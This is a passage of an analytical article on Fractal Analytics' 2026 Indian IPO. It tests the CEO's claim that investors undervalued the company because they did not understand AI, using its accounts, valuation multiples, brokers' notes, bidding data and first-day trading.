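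Velamakanni became chair of Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, on 23 April, according to Fractal's *Srikanth Velamakanni Appointed Chairperson of Nasscom* (2026), and from then on he was often defending the whole industry as well as his own company. In *100x Growth Possible Despite AI Deflationary Pressures* (2026), an NDTV Profit interview dated the next day, he responded to the fear that AI would shrink technology companies' revenue. He said AI might cut the work in a task to a tenth, but the world needs a thousand times more technology, which leaves room for hundredfold growth. He thought this was obvious without extensive research, and his evidence was how clunky business software is. An investor could understand this argument and still doubt that the world needs a thousand times more technology.

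In a results interview with CNBC-TV18 on 11 May, *A Strong Q4 For Fractal Analytics* (2026), he told the presenter that around the time of the IPO she had often asked "how in a stable way can we make money all the time". On NDTV Profit on 24 July, in *Can Fractal Analytics Return To 30% Growth?* (2026), he said people had asked during the IPO whether Fractal's margins would be consistent, and he conceded that its operating margins had been "up and down a little bit". He did not say who had asked. These are ordinary questions about profit, which he accepted had some basis, and they support the view that at least some of the doubters had understood the company's accounts.

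Shortly before the May interview, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had announced a business to help large companies use AI. The presenter said the news was affecting Indian technology services companies, but Velamakanni called it "an enormous validation" of Fractal's work, saying it showed that AI models alone were not enough for big companies. A sceptical investor could accept his reasoning and still worry that OpenAI had become a competitor.

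Velamakanni's tone changed most clearly in June, in CNBC-TV18's *Fractal Analytics FY27 Outlook* (2026), which is dated Sunday 21 June but apparently aired the next morning. The presenter asked him about a proposal by Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, that technology companies should consider leaving the stock market to invest without pressure over quarterly profits. Velamakanni agreed that this could make sense for a company that had to reinvent itself. But he said that companies did not have to do it, because "the market will understand" if they accept lower margins for a time and spend more on research.

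He blamed "peak fear" for the state of technology services shares. Fear is a different explanation from ignorance, but it still implies that prices were too low. He was discussing established services companies in the interview, so he was not directly retracting what he told Mint about AI. Yet he now expected public investors to follow a fairly complicated argument about research spending and future profit, although he had said in February that they neither understood nor liked complexity.

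*Srikanth Velamakanni*, CEOInterviews.AI's profile of his appearances up to October, contains no quotation that repeats the February complaint. The profile includes only a selection of quotations, so he may still have repeated it, but the published record suggests that he had at least stopped raising it regularly.

Velamakanni may still have held a milder version of his view about scarce AI shares. In a Reuters interview published on 16 November in VCCircle as *Fractal in talks with up to 25 AI startups for acquisitions* (2026), he said that Anthropic's planned IPO, if it succeeded, would be a major tailwind for AI companies, including Fractal. Anthropic's shares would give investors another company to compare with Fractal, but he may have meant only that the IPO would improve the mood. He also warned that the debt American companies had taken on to build AI infrastructure posed a structural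 risk.

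## Fractal's accounts and the prices of comparable companies

At ₹900 a share, Fractal's post-issue valuation was 44, 70 or 96 times its FY25 profit, depending on which staff costs and one-off gains an investor counted. A careful reader of the accounts could therefore have thought the shares fairly cheap or very expensive, regardless of their views on AI.

### Growth, clients and research

Fractal's revenue grew by 26% in FY25, up from 11% the year before. The company says its revenue grew by an average of 18% a year over the two years from FY23, compared with 11% for the worldwide market in outsourced data, analytics and AI work. The market figure comes from Everest Group, a research firm that Fractal paid to study its industry.

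Most of this growth came from existing clients. Fractal.ai's net revenue retention, which compares what the same clients spent in one year and the next, was 121% in FY25. Those clients therefore spent 21% more, even after counting the ones that cut back, which accounts for about 21 of the division's 25 percentage points of growth. The number of clients paying more than $20 million a year rose from one to five in two years. The ten largest had stayed for more than eight years on average, according to the draft prospectus, part of which India Infoline reproduces. Investors can reasonably pay more for such a business because it can grow without winning a new set of clients every year.

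The trend had weakened by the time of the IPO. In the half-year to September 2025, revenue was 20% higher than a year earlier, and net revenue retention had fallen from 119% to 114%. This was still good growth, but at a P/E near 70 investors are paying for many years of it, so even a mild slowdown matters.

Research spending also supports a high price, since new products could raise future profit. Fractal spent ₹1.44 billion on research in FY25, or 5.2% of revenue, and held 28 patents by January 2026. However, its research spending rose only 1% from FY24, when it was 6.5% of revenue. Keeping the share at 6.5% would have cost another ₹0.36 billion, though not all of this would have reduced profit immediately, because the research figure includes capital spending. The share recovered to 6.1% in the half-year to September, according to Yadav (2026) in *"Subscribe for Long-Term" to Fractal Analytics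 Ltd*, a note from the brokerage Choice. *Fractal Reports Profit Growth of 109% for Q4* (2026), the company's results announcement, puts it above 6%.

### Staff costs, concentration and cash

Pay and benefits were 72.5% of revenue in FY25, down from 81% in FY23, and staff stock options were another 2.9%, down from 8%. The improvement in FY25 came partly from revenue growing twice as fast as the workforce, which expanded by 13%. But in September 2025 Fractal had 20% more employees than a year earlier, and its revenue had also risen by 20%. The latest figures don't support the idea that Fractal can grow without hiring at the same pace, though one half-year is weak evidence because a company may hire ahead of new work.

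The ten largest clients supplied 54% of Fractal.ai's revenue in FY25, and the twenty largest supplied 70%. The largest single client accounted for only 8.2% in the half-year to September, according to Fractal Analytics. This concentration is linked to the high retention figure, because Fractal usually starts with one team at a client and then sells to others, as The Daily Brief explains. It therefore comes to depend most on the clients where it has been most successful. If the ten largest clients had each cut their spending by a fifth, Fractal would have lost ₹2.9 billion of revenue, more than its FY25 profit. It could have offset some of that loss by reducing staff, but probably not immediately.

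Fractal Analytics earned 65% of its revenue in the United States and 8% in India, according to its allotment notice. A slowdown in American corporate spending or a fall in the dollar would therefore hurt its profit, whatever happened in India. The split also gives Velamakanni's complaint some support, because fund managers in Mumbai may know an Indian bank or retailer as customers, but few would have come across Fractal's work for American companies.

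Fractal had a short record of profit. It made a loss in FY24, and its FY23 profit of ₹1.94 billion came from a ₹5.41 billion accounting gain, recorded when it stopped treating Qure.ai, a medical AI business, as a subsidiary and revalued its remaining stake. Before tax and exceptional items such as this gain, Fractal lost ₹2.1 billion in FY23 and ₹0.25 billion in FY24, then earned ₹2.1 billion in FY25. Investors could see this as a turnaround of ₹4.2 billion in two years or as only one good year.

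Operating cash flow, the cash from running the business, was minus ₹0.21 billion in the half-year to September 2025. The first half of FY25 had also been weak, at ₹0.08 billion, but the full year brought in ₹3.97 billion. By Yadav's figures, operations generated ₹2.38 billion in the latest half before changes in working capital, the money tied up in day-to-day trading. Those changes absorbed ₹2.29 billion, and tax made the total negative. The Daily Brief attributes the working-capital outflow to payments to suppliers and to work that Fractal had done but not yet billed. If clients paid for that work as usual once billed, the cash would return, so the negative figure was more a reason to watch collections than evidence of an unprofitable business.

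### Three versions of FY25 profit

Two unusual items increased reported profit for FY25. Fractal recorded an exceptional gain of ₹0.27 billion, and a cut in India's tax on long-term capital gains let it cancel ₹0.37 billion of tax that it had expected to pay later. The cancellation reduced its tax charge to 7% of pre-tax profit. Without the two items, and allowing for the tax on the gain, profit would have been about ₹1.61 billion.

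The company preferred a higher figure, an adjusted profit of ₹3.48 billion. This excludes the exceptional gain, as well as the cost of stock options, certain staff bonuses and Fractal's share of Qure.ai's losses, but includes the benefit of the tax change.

| Measure of FY25 profit | Amount | Post-issue valuation as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by the company | ₹3.48 billion | 44 |
| Reported | ₹2.21 billion | 70 |
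| Without the exceptional gain and tax benefit | ₹1.61 billion | 96 |

The adjusted figure is hard to accept in full. Stock options cost no cash, but they give staff part of the company at other shareholders' expense. Some of the bonuses were meant to retain employees of businesses Fractal had bought, and the company planned to use IPO money for more acquisitions. Excluding Qure.ai's losses is easier to defend, because Fractal could sell that stake, which was valued at ₹3.82 billion in its books in September 2025.

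Reading the accounts closely could also make the company look better. Although profit fell slightly in the half-year to September 2025, profit before tax and exceptional items nearly doubled, from ₹0.53 billion to ₹1.04 billion. The two measures moved in different directions mostly because a tax credit in the earlier period had become a tax charge. But part of the increase in profit before tax came from lower interest and stock option costs. Adjusted EBITDA, the company's measure of profit before interest, tax and the gradual writing-off of assets, rose by only 13%, more slowly than revenue.

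### AI company or services company

The label matters because software and services companies turn growth into profit differently. Suppose two companies each have revenue of ₹100 and costs of ₹90. The first sells its employees' time, so doubling its revenue also doubles its costs, and profit rises from ₹10 to ₹20. The second sells software, and half its costs stay the same however many customers it has. When its revenue doubles, its costs rise only to ₹135 and its profit reaches ₹65. Investors who expect the second outcome will pay a much higher P/E, even though both companies currently earn the same profit.

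Fractal charges for its employees' hours under some contracts. Under others, it charges a fixed price, a fee for an agreed result, or a subscription or licence fee. It does not publish the revenue from each type of contract. It reports Fractal Alpha separately, but that division brought in only 2.3% of revenue in FY25 and lost ₹0.28 billion. Fractal's main products belong to Fractal.ai, whose results combine products and services.

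The Daily Brief called product revenue the figure that investors most wanted. It added that investors could not tell from the accounts whether Fractal sold its products only as part of service projects. Publishing the figure would therefore have been a simple way to clear up some of the misunderstanding that Velamakanni complained of. Fractal may have had good reasons not to publish it, such as the difficulty of dividing the price of a joint contract between products and services. But an investor who assumed that product revenue was small because the company had not shown otherwise was being cautious, and did not necessarily misunderstand AI.

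ICICI Securities' *Capturing AI Revolution with Enterprise Solutions* (2026) makes the best case for treating Fractal as more than a services company. Consulting projects give Fractal detailed knowledge of a client's decisions, which it can build into software and sell again at little extra cost. Once the software is part of a client's daily work, switching to a rival is expensive. The brokerage presented this as a long-term opportunity and said margins could stay volatile in the meantime.

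The industry study that Fractal commissioned shows how much could depend on the answer. Everest Group's *Industry Overview* (2026) estimates that companies spent $143 billion on outsourced data, analytics and AI services in FY25, of which core AI work made up $46 billion. By FY30 it expects $310 billion and $172 billion. These totals imply growth of about 30% a year for core AI work but only 7% for everything else, such as organising data. If Fractal's profit grew at each of these rates and its share price stayed at ₹900, its P/E of 70 would change as follows:

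| Fractal's profit grows like | Yearly growth | P/E after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI work | 30% | 19 |
| The whole market | 17% | 32 |
| The rest of the market | 7% | 49 |

An investor who placed Fractal in the first row could consider ₹900 a bargain, while one who placed it in the last row would avoid the shares. The forecasts are uncertain and Fractal paid for them, but even an investor who trusted them would have had to guess how much of Fractal's revenue came from core AI work.

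Knowing more about AI would not always have made an investor keener on Fractal. The company supported its claim to be unusual by pointing to its four generative AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems. Way2Wealth, another brokerage, describes Fathom-R1-14B as one of these foundation models. ICICI Securities reports that Fractal made it by further training an existing model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for $499. A specialist might admire the low cost but conclude that competitors could do the same, a risk Fractal itself disclosed, and so might pay less than someone impressed by the word "foundation".

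### The warning about generative AI

Fractal's prospectus warned that generative AI could reduce its revenue. According to The Daily Brief, the warning concerned tools that let people build software with little code or by asking for it in ordinary language. These tools make a client's own staff more productive, so the client may need fewer outside specialists. Fractal might then be left to maintain and supervise systems it would once have built. ICICI Securities also listed a rise in such in-house work among the main risks to Fractal.

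Everest Group estimated that companies already did about 60% of their digital work themselves, but it expected outsourcing to keep growing because it thought they would struggle to hire enough AI engineers and other specialists. The argument is sound as long as the work needs scarce specialists. If AI tools let ordinary analysts do it, one of the main reasons to hire Fractal weakens. Both sides assume that AI will become more useful, but they disagree about who will earn the money.

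Fractal's figures up to September 2025 show no general loss of work to clients' own teams, since existing clients were still spending 14% more than a year before. But clients could still move work in-house later. At a P/E of 70, a buyer is paying mostly for profits many years away, so a threat that might take five years to arrive can reasonably lower the price today.

Generative AI also gives Fractal new costs for computing and access to other companies' models. The Daily Brief found a disclosure that usage limits on models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had delayed some of Fractal's work. Fractal's cloud and communication costs rose by 31% in FY25 but were only 1.5% of revenue, so they were a minor concern compared with the possible loss of clients' work.

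### A company without peers

Investors usually judge a P/E by comparing it with those of similar companies. To support its claim that no listed company was comparable, Fractal gave a different reason for rejecting each group of possible peers:

- Diversified IT companies also sell cloud, cybersecurity and other services. This would exclude India's large IT exporters, such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, and the smaller Happiest Minds.
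- Specialist data and analytics firms mainly sell services made to order and have few patents or AI models of their own. LatentView, an Indian analytics company that was already listed, would belong here.
- Product companies earn much of their revenue from software licences. The American companies C3.ai and Palantir fit this description.

Investors can still compare Fractal with other companies despite the real differences between them. A useful peer needs similar growth, profitability and risks, but need not sell the same things. Almost any company could describe itself as unique by combining enough features. Fractal's statement also weakens Velamakanni's point about the shortage of AI shares, because his own company told investors that they had nothing to compare it with. It could instead have shown them the nearest companies and explained why it deserved a higher or lower price.

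Fractal gave investors one outside figure for comparison, the Nifty 50's P/E, which was about a third of its own. The comparison is rough because the index includes banks, carmakers and other slow-growing businesses. If the share price stayed at ₹900 and profit grew by 18% a year, as revenue has since FY23, Fractal's P/E would take nearly seven years to fall to the index's level. At FY25's growth rate of 26%, it would take nearly five.

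A large cut from a private valuation can still leave a company more expensive than its peers. The table applies other P/Es to Fractal's FY25 profit of ₹13.36 a share. Only the Nifty 50 figure is real, and the other two are invented to show the effect:

| P/E used for comparison | Fractal share price at that P/E | Premium at July's ₹1,110 | Premium at the IPO's ₹900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.35 (Nifty 50) | ₹299 | 272% | 201% |
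| 40 (invented peer) | ₹534 | 108% | 68% |
| 50 (invented peer) | ₹668 | 66% | 35% |

The IPO price valued Fractal at 67 times earnings, a premium over any company with a lower P/E. Investors who paid it were already crediting Fractal with faster growth or better prospects than those companies had. They had to judge how large a premium Fractal had earned, whereas Velamakanni's complaint assumes that the July valuation was the correct starting point.

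The valuations of American AI companies could justify a higher price for Fractal only if its business resembled theirs. In its review of the IPO, Entrepreneur India noted that shares of C3.ai and the data company Snowflake both more than doubled on their first day of trading in 2020, and contrasted Snowflake's recurring revenue with Fractal's reliance on services. The two listings are only weak evidence of what Fractal was worth, because they took place more than five years earlier in another country and a first-day jump reflects how far a bank underestimated demand rather than a company's value. C3.ai is also an awkward peer because the draft prospectus names it as one of Fractal's ten largest clients, so trouble at C3.ai could reduce Fractal's revenue.

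### What brokers told their clients

Indian brokers publish short notes before an IPO to help their clients decide whether to bid. The notes on Fractal are a good test of Velamakanni's claim, because Indian analysts wrote them for Indian investors in the same few days as his interviews.

Yadav recommended that Choice's clients subscribe for the long term, which is a weaker rating than a plain "subscribe". Choice gives it to companies that have relatively good growth prospects but cause "valuation discomfort", and keeps "subscribe" for those it also considers comfortably priced. Yadav expected subscriptions and software to raise profit over time, but warned that slow adoption of the Cogentiq platform could hold back growth.

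Sushil Finance called the issue "very aggressively priced". It suggested that only investors with a high appetite for risk should apply, and that they should invest for the long term. Its P/E of 109 for Fractal was based on doubling first-half profit.

JM Financial Services and JKBFSL circulated the same analysis, so they count as one opinion. It calculated a P/E of 80 from profit over the latest twelve months. That profit figure is close to profit excluding exceptional gains. The JKBFSL version scored the IPO 44 out of 100. ICICI Securities and HDFC Securities' *Fractal Analytics Limited* (2026) gave no rating, while GEPL Capital's *Fractal Analytics Limited* (2026) and SMIFS's *Fractal Analytics Ltd* (2026) advised clients to subscribe.

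| Broker | Advice | P/E given |
|---|---|---|
| GEPL Capital and SMIFS | Subscribe | – |
| Yadav (Choice) | Subscribe for the long term | 70.8 |
| Sushil Finance | Suitable for high-risk investors | 109.1 |
| SBICAP Securities | Neutral | 73.7 |
| JKBFSL | 44 out of 100 | 80.4 |
| ICICI Securities | Unrated | 70.1 |
| HDFC Securities | Unrated | – |

Yadav, Sushil Finance and ICICI Securities all described AI as a source of growth for Fractal. They had doubts about the company's price, uneven profits and reliance on a few clients and markets. ICICI Securities thought analytics was becoming a core expense that clients would keep paying, while Yadav considered it discretionary and likely to be cut in a downturn. This disagreement had little to do with technology, but if Yadav was right, Fractal's revenue was riskier and its shares deserved a lower P/E.

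The notes are imperfect evidence of understanding. Much of their description of Fractal's technology closely follows the prospectus, which an analyst can repeat without grasping it, and they also contain mistakes. ICICI Securities listed research spending for FY23 to FY25 in reverse order, which made FY25's share look higher than FY23's when it was lower. Both ICICI Securities and Sushil Finance reported that profit had grown by about 7% a year since FY23, although the FY23 profit existed only because of the Qure.ai gain. That figure left out most of Fractal's progress, because before tax and exceptional items the company had gone from a large loss to a profit of similar size.

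Velamakanni could fairly have complained about that last error, which may have put off some investors. But it was a misreading of accounts, and teaching investors about AI would not have corrected it.

On the day of the listing, PL's *Scaling AI-Led analytics, improving unit economics* (2026) reached a more optimistic target of ₹1,260 a share by using forecast earnings for FY28, more than two years away. PL is also an Indian brokerage, so local opinions of the shares' value ranged from well below the IPO price to well above the July price.

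### Other IPOs as a test

Indian companies in more familiar businesses also went public below their private valuations, which weakens the claim that investors marked Fractal down because they did not understand AI. In August, VCCircle's *Reality check at IPOs as public market knocks down private market valuations* (2026) described such markdowns as a feature of the IPO market generally, after months of worry about tariffs and geopolitical tension. VCCircle also reported that Gaja Capital, one of the private equity firms that had bought Fractal shares in July 2025, trimmed its own IPO. Gaja invests money for others, a business stock market investors already know.

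This weakens Velamakanni's explanation but doesn't rule it out. Conditions in August were different from those in February, and a smaller issue doesn't necessarily mean a lower valuation, as Fractal's own case shows. A firm conclusion would require knowing how much each company cut and how many priced above their last private round. If most companies outside AI had raised their valuations while Fractal's fell by 19%, the difference would still need an explanation specific to Fractal or to AI.

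Earlier IPOs offer a different test, of whether Indian investors avoid unfamiliar businesses. The abridged prospectus lists recent offerings run by Fractal's four banks. Of the 15 with a share price 30 days after listing, 13 were above their offer price, and the middle result was a gain of 18%. Several were young internet companies:

| Company | Business | Change after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Company | Home services app | +54% |
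| Meesho | Online marketplace | +49% |
| Billionbrains Garage Ventures | Owner of the investing app Groww | +45% |
| PhysicsWallah | Online and classroom tutoring | +23% |
| Pine Labs | Payment technology | +7% |
| Lenskart | Eyewear retailer | +2% |

These gains measure demand after each company had set its price, so they do not show whether that price was above or below an earlier private valuation. But they show that Indian investors were willing to buy shares in new kinds of business only months before Fractal's IPO, so a general dislike of complexity is unlikely to explain its lower price. AI may still have been harder to understand than a home services app, but investors also had a reason to doubt Fractal that did not apply to most of these companies, because the technology Fractal sold might let its clients manage without the company.

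## Who bid, and how the shares opened

Fractal announced its price band on 4 February. That day the Nifty IT, an index of ten Indian technology companies, fell 5.9%, its steepest one-day drop since 23 March 2020, as Sethuraman (2026) reported in *Worst week in 4 months*. When Fractal's shares began trading on 16 February, the index was about 15% below its level the day before the announcement. A weak reception for Fractal could therefore reflect its price, market sentiment that fortnight, or both.

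### The fall in IT shares

Most reports named new products from Anthropic as the trigger. On 30 January the company released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent, to automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. Software and data analytics shares fell first in the United States and Europe, according to Kumar M and Tandon (2026), and Indian IT exporters followed because they rely on large workforces for client projects. On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a model it said could produce financial analyses in hours rather than days.

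The Nifty IT index fell 6.4% that week and another 8.2% the next, which was its worst week since April 2025, according to Rediff's *Friday the 13th caps a week of AI-sparked horror in IT stocks* (2026). Indian IT stocks lost $50 billion in February up to the 13th, according to Reuters' *AI fears wipe out $50 billion from Indian IT stocks in February* (2026).

Reports also gave reasons other than AI for the fall in technology shares. The Nifty IT index fell 5.5% on 12 February after strong American jobs data made early interest rate cuts less likely, according to DSIJ's *Nifty 50 Falls 0.57%, Snaps 4-Day Rally* (2026). Industry experts quoted in Rediff's *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?* (2026) saw a correction of stretched valuations. The trouble was specific to technology, since the broader Nifty 50 had gained about 1.5% in the week to 6 February on news of a trade deal with the United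 States.

Clients pay Fractal for data analysis, one of the tasks the plug-ins automate, though some investors might have counted it among the winners because it was selling itself as an AI company. The investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Rediff, warned that such tools could erode IT firms' revenue from application services, and added that past cuts to growth forecasts had usually lowered P/Es too. Fractal, with a P/E of 67, was exposed to both lower profit and a lower P/E, and the two effects multiply. If a company earns ₹10 a share and has a P/E of 60, its shares cost ₹600. If expected profit falls to ₹9 a share and the P/E to 50, they cost ₹450, so the price falls 25% when expected profit falls only 10%.

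J.P. Morgan disagreed, calling the idea that AI could replace IT services firms "overly simplistic" because companies that let AI agents rewrite their software would need a lot of help to make it work. Velamakanni later made much the same argument about OpenAI's move into services. G Chokkalingam, founder of the research firm Equinomics, told Sethuraman that the sell-off was an overreaction, though he also thought the best years for IT shares were over. They and the sellers disagreed about how AI would change the industry's revenue, so the sellers had taken AI seriously even if they were wrong.

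### Bids by class

The allotment notice from Fractal Analytics gives the final count of bids, before the removal of invalid applications:

| Class | Shares on offer (million) | Shares bid for (million) | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional, without anchors | 9.25 | 40.53 | 4.38 |
| Retail | 3.08 | 3.37 | 1.09 |
| Non-institutional, up to ₹1 million | 1.54 | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| Non-institutional, above ₹1 million | 3.08 | 3.83 | 1.24 |
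| Employees | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| **Total** | **17.69** | **49.53** | **2.80** |

Fifty institutions accounted for 82% of the shares bid for. All other bidders together asked for 9.0 million shares, only 7% more than the 8.4 million set aside for them.

Even that margin mostly disappeared once invalid applications were removed. Valid retail bids came to 3.12 million shares, almost exactly the number available. People who applied for 16 shares received all 16, and those who applied for 208 received about 206. A quota that only just filled is poor evidence of the "strong interest from retail investors" described by a partner at White & Case, which worked on the sale.

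Most newspapers reported a total subscription of 2.66 times, not the notice's 2.80, because the two figures assume different numbers of shares on offer. Zee Business' *Fractal Analytics IPO closes with 2.6x subscription led by QIBs* (2026) reports exchange data showing bids for 49.4 million shares against about 18.6 million on offer. Fractal had fixed the size of its issue in rupees, so a lower price meant more shares. The exchanges' total matches the number of shares at ₹857, the bottom of the price band, while the notice uses the final price of ₹900. This also explains why the exchanges put institutional subscription at 4.18 times and retail at 1.03. The notice's figures are better because they use the price that bidders paid.

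The retail and non-institutional quotas both filled on the last afternoon of bidding. Reports that retail investors had left part of their quota unsold came from earlier counts. At 1:39 pm that day, retail subscription was 77% and non-institutional 45%, according to the Reuters story in DealStreetAsia. On the day of the listing, a Reuters brief on Zerodha still described both quotas as under-subscribed. At the final count, only employees and the smaller non-institutional bidders had bid for fewer shares than were reserved for them.

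### A late rush

By the end of the second day, bids covered only 20% of the shares on offer, according to Arihant Capital's *Fractal Analytics IPO subscribed 20%* (2026). More than 90% of the final demand therefore came on the third and last day, and almost half of it after 1:39 pm.

The institutions' slow start is weak evidence of what they thought of Fractal, because they had reasons to wait. A bid on Monday earned no better allotment than one on Wednesday, but it tied up the bidder's money for longer. Waiting also gave institutions two more days to see whether the sell-off in IT shares would resume. Kotak Neo's *Fractal Analytics Lists At 3% Discount On NSE* (2026) called their late bidding a "dramatic turnaround", but Kotak Neo belongs to the same group as one of the banks that ran the sale.

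Non-institutional subscription more than doubled in the afternoon, after the exchanges had shown that institutions had already bid for twice their quota. Some of these smaller bidders may have been following the institutions rather than judging the company for themselves. Rock's theory of underpricing, in which uninformed investors fear getting stuck with shares that informed investors don't want, would give them a good reason to wait.

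The grey market premium also fell, from about ₹180 to ₹28 by the time of the listing, according to Outlook Money's *Fractal Analytics IPO Listing* (2026). Business Today called the premium mild during the bidding, so much of the fall probably happened earlier. If traders measured the ₹180 from the top of the price band, they were at one point paying about ₹1,080, close to the July price of ₹1,110.

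But Business Today reported that the grey-market premium had turned into a discount of ₹28 to ₹30 by the listing. The opening price of ₹876 fits that report better, though the grey market keeps no official record that could confirm either account. Either way, grey-market traders had stopped expecting a large first-day gain.

### What the bids can show

The bids show little about what investors thought Fractal was worth, because the price band stopped anyone from bidding more than ₹900. A fund that valued the shares at ₹1,300 looks the same in the record as one that valued them at ₹901. In the exchanges' final tally, 90.2% of bids were at ₹900 and 9.2% were at the cut-off price, meaning the bidder accepts whatever final price the company sets. Only 0.6% named a price below ₹900.

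Enough institutions were willing to pay ₹900 to fill their quota several times over, so professional investors in general were not refusing to buy shares in an AI company. The bids don't show that they would have paid July's ₹1,110.

The institutional subscription figure of 4.38 also overstates demand, for two reasons. First, it leaves out the anchor investors, who had already taken 60% of the institutional quota and had applied for only 4.5% more shares than they got. Including them, institutions applied for 55.0 million shares, 2.4 times the 23.1 million available. The banks may have agreed the size of each anchor's order beforehand, which would leave little excess to record. Second, an institution that expects to receive only a quarter of its bid can ask for four times what it wants. Its bank has to block the full sum, which limits this but doesn't prevent it.

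Weak demand from employees looks like a warning from the people who knew Fractal best. They could buy at ₹815, so they would have lost money only if the shares fell more than 9% below the offer price. Yet they bid for only 65% of their quota, or 52% excluding invalid applications.

Employees may have held back for reasons other than doubts about the company. Many already had options on Fractal shares, and anyone who invested savings in their employer risked losing both the savings and their salary if it failed. Fractal could also offer the shares in the United States only to large institutional buyers, which excluded ordinary American staff. Some employees were evidently keen, as 221 of them each applied for 608 shares, the largest order in the employee class, and together they took 35% of the shares that employees received.

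### Who the institutions were

On 6 February, 41 anchor investors bought 13.87 million shares for ₹12.48 billion. Outlook Business' *Fractal Analytics Mobilises ₹1,248 Cr from Anchor Investors* counted 52 investors, but 52 is the number of applications, and a fund house can apply through several of its funds. The two largest Indian buyers, neither of them an AI specialist, were SBI Small Cap Fund (₹1.05 billion) and the Life Insurance Corporation of India (₹1.0 billion).

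The allotment notice breaks down the institutional shares by type of investor:

| Type of investor | Anchor shares (million) | Other institutional shares (million) | Share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian mutual funds | 5.28 | 6.57 | 51% |
| Foreign portfolio investors | 4.74 | 2.00 | 29% |
| Insurers | 2.79 | 0.29 | 13% |
| Others | 1.07 | 0.63 | 7% |

These figures give a rough test of whether foreign funds were keener on Fractal than Indian funds were. The anchor column is weak evidence because Fractal and its banks chose who got those shares and had to reserve a third of them for Indian mutual funds. The other column covers shares that institutions received in proportion to their bids, apart from 5% kept for mutual funds. Indian mutual funds took 69% of those shares and foreign investors 21%, so most of the institutional demand in open bidding came from India.

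Foreign funds may have stayed away for reasons unrelated to Fractal, such as the weak rupee, and nobody knows how many Indian funds looked at the company and declined. Even so, Indian mutual funds ended up with about 38% of the entire issue, and the overall pattern is the reverse of what we would expect if Velamakanni were right.

Reports conflict on whether Gulf investors took part in the anchor round. EnterpriseAM's *Fractal Analytics drops 5% on debut, valued at INR 148.1 bn* reported that Gulf sovereign and institutional investors had stayed out, and treated this as a sign of tepid interest in Indian AI firms. But Manchanada's *Fractal raises Rs 1,248 Cr from anchor investors ahead of IPO* cited a regulatory filing and named the Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, among the anchors. Entrepreneur named it too, in wording so similar that the two reports probably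 share a source.

The Kuwaiti fund probably did invest, because a filing that names it as a buyer is better evidence than a general statement that Gulf investors were absent. Neither report gives the size of the fund's purchase, so EnterpriseAM may still be right that Gulf interest was slight.

### The first day of trading

Fractal's shares opened on 16 February at ₹876 on the National Stock Exchange (NSE), 2.7% below the offer price of ₹900, and at ₹900 on BSE. The NSE price is the better guide because 94% of the day's trading took place there. The shares reached ₹897.30 on the NSE but not the offer price, according to PTI's *Fractal Analytics stock ends 7 pc lower in debut trade* (2026).

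Published closing prices differ:

| Source | Exchange | Close | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caproasia | NSE | ₹847.15 | 5.9% |
| PTI | NSE | ₹837.70 | 6.92% |
| PTI | BSE | ₹847.40 | 5.84% |
| TechCrunch | Not given | ₹873.70 | 7% |

TechCrunch reported that the shares closed at ₹873.70, down 7%, but that price would be a fall of only 2.9%. It almost certainly swapped two digits of ₹837.70, the close PTI reported, which does match a 7% fall.

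That leaves two closing prices for the NSE, ₹847.15 and ₹837.70. The stock data site Trendlyne showed ₹847.15 at 3:31 pm, a minute after trading ended. The next day, a Reuters brief published on Zerodha reported a rise of 5.6% to ₹895, which implies a previous close of about ₹847.50. The official close was therefore ₹847.15, 5.9% below the offer price. PTI may have used the last trade of the day, whereas the NSE's official close was an average over the final half-hour.

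The wider market does not explain the fall during the day. The Nifty 50 rose 0.8%, and even the Nifty IT closed slightly higher after three days of losses, according to *Nifty 50 closes higher after 2 days; energy, banks rise* (Prakash, 2026). Shivani Nyati of the brokerage Swastika Investmart told Reuters that high valuations and volatile technology shares worldwide had dampened enthusiasm for Fractal.

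Aye Finance, a lender that had sold shares worth ₹10.1 billion in its IPO, listed on the same exchanges that morning. It opened at its offer price of ₹129 and closed at ₹128.90 on BSE, according to JKBFSL. BasisPoint Insight's *Equities End Higher for Second Day Led by IT, Banks* (2026) reported that it rose 9% on the NSE the next day. Investors were evidently still willing to buy some new shares. But Shadowfax, a delivery company, had also struggled on its recent debut, so Fractal's trouble was not unique to AI companies.

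First-day losses were fairly unusual for public issues handled by Fractal's banks. Of their 88 issues over the previous three years, 17, or about one in five, closed below the offer price on the day they listed.

### Was any money left on the table?

At the first-day close, the money left on the table came to:

(₹847.15 − ₹900) × 31.52 million = −₹1.67 billion

Employees had paid ₹815 a share for their 0.38 million shares and had a gain of ₹32 a share. Including that gain, buyers had a combined loss of ₹1.63 billion. Of the ₹1.67 billion that buyers overpaid, about ₹1.06 billion went to selling shareholders and the rest to Fractal.

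On this measure, Velamakanni's claim to have left "a lot of money on the table" was wrong. But he made it before much of the fall in IT shares, and a price that is generous when a company sets it can look expensive two weeks later. The Nifty IT index can be used to allow roughly for this. It closed at 36,346 on 4 February and 35,095 on 11 February, according to Business Standard's *Quick Wrap* (2026) for those days. It was at about 32,750 on the day Fractal listed, based on the *Quick Wrap* for 18 February and the 1% rise on 17 February reported in Informist's *Rise on short covering; IT cos rebound after sell-off* (2026).

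Suppose that Fractal's value moved exactly in line with the index. Reversing the index's fall then shows what the first-day close would have been in the market of an earlier date:

| Market as it stood at the close on | Fall in the Nifty IT by 16 February | Adjusted first-day close | Gain on ₹900 | Money left on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February, when the directors declared the band justified | 15% | ₹999 | 11% | ₹3.1 billion |
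| 4 February, when Fractal announced the band | 10% | ₹940 | 4% | ₹1.3 billion |
| 11 February, when bidding closed | 7% | ₹908 | 1% | ₹0.2 billion |

The top row is the most favourable to Velamakanni. It suggests that Fractal and its banks did build a discount into the band, and that most of that discount had gone from the market by the time bidding closed. Still, 11% would have been a modest concession by local standards, well under half the average first-day gain of 29% on India's main exchanges in FY25, and smaller than the 23% gap between ₹900 and July's price.

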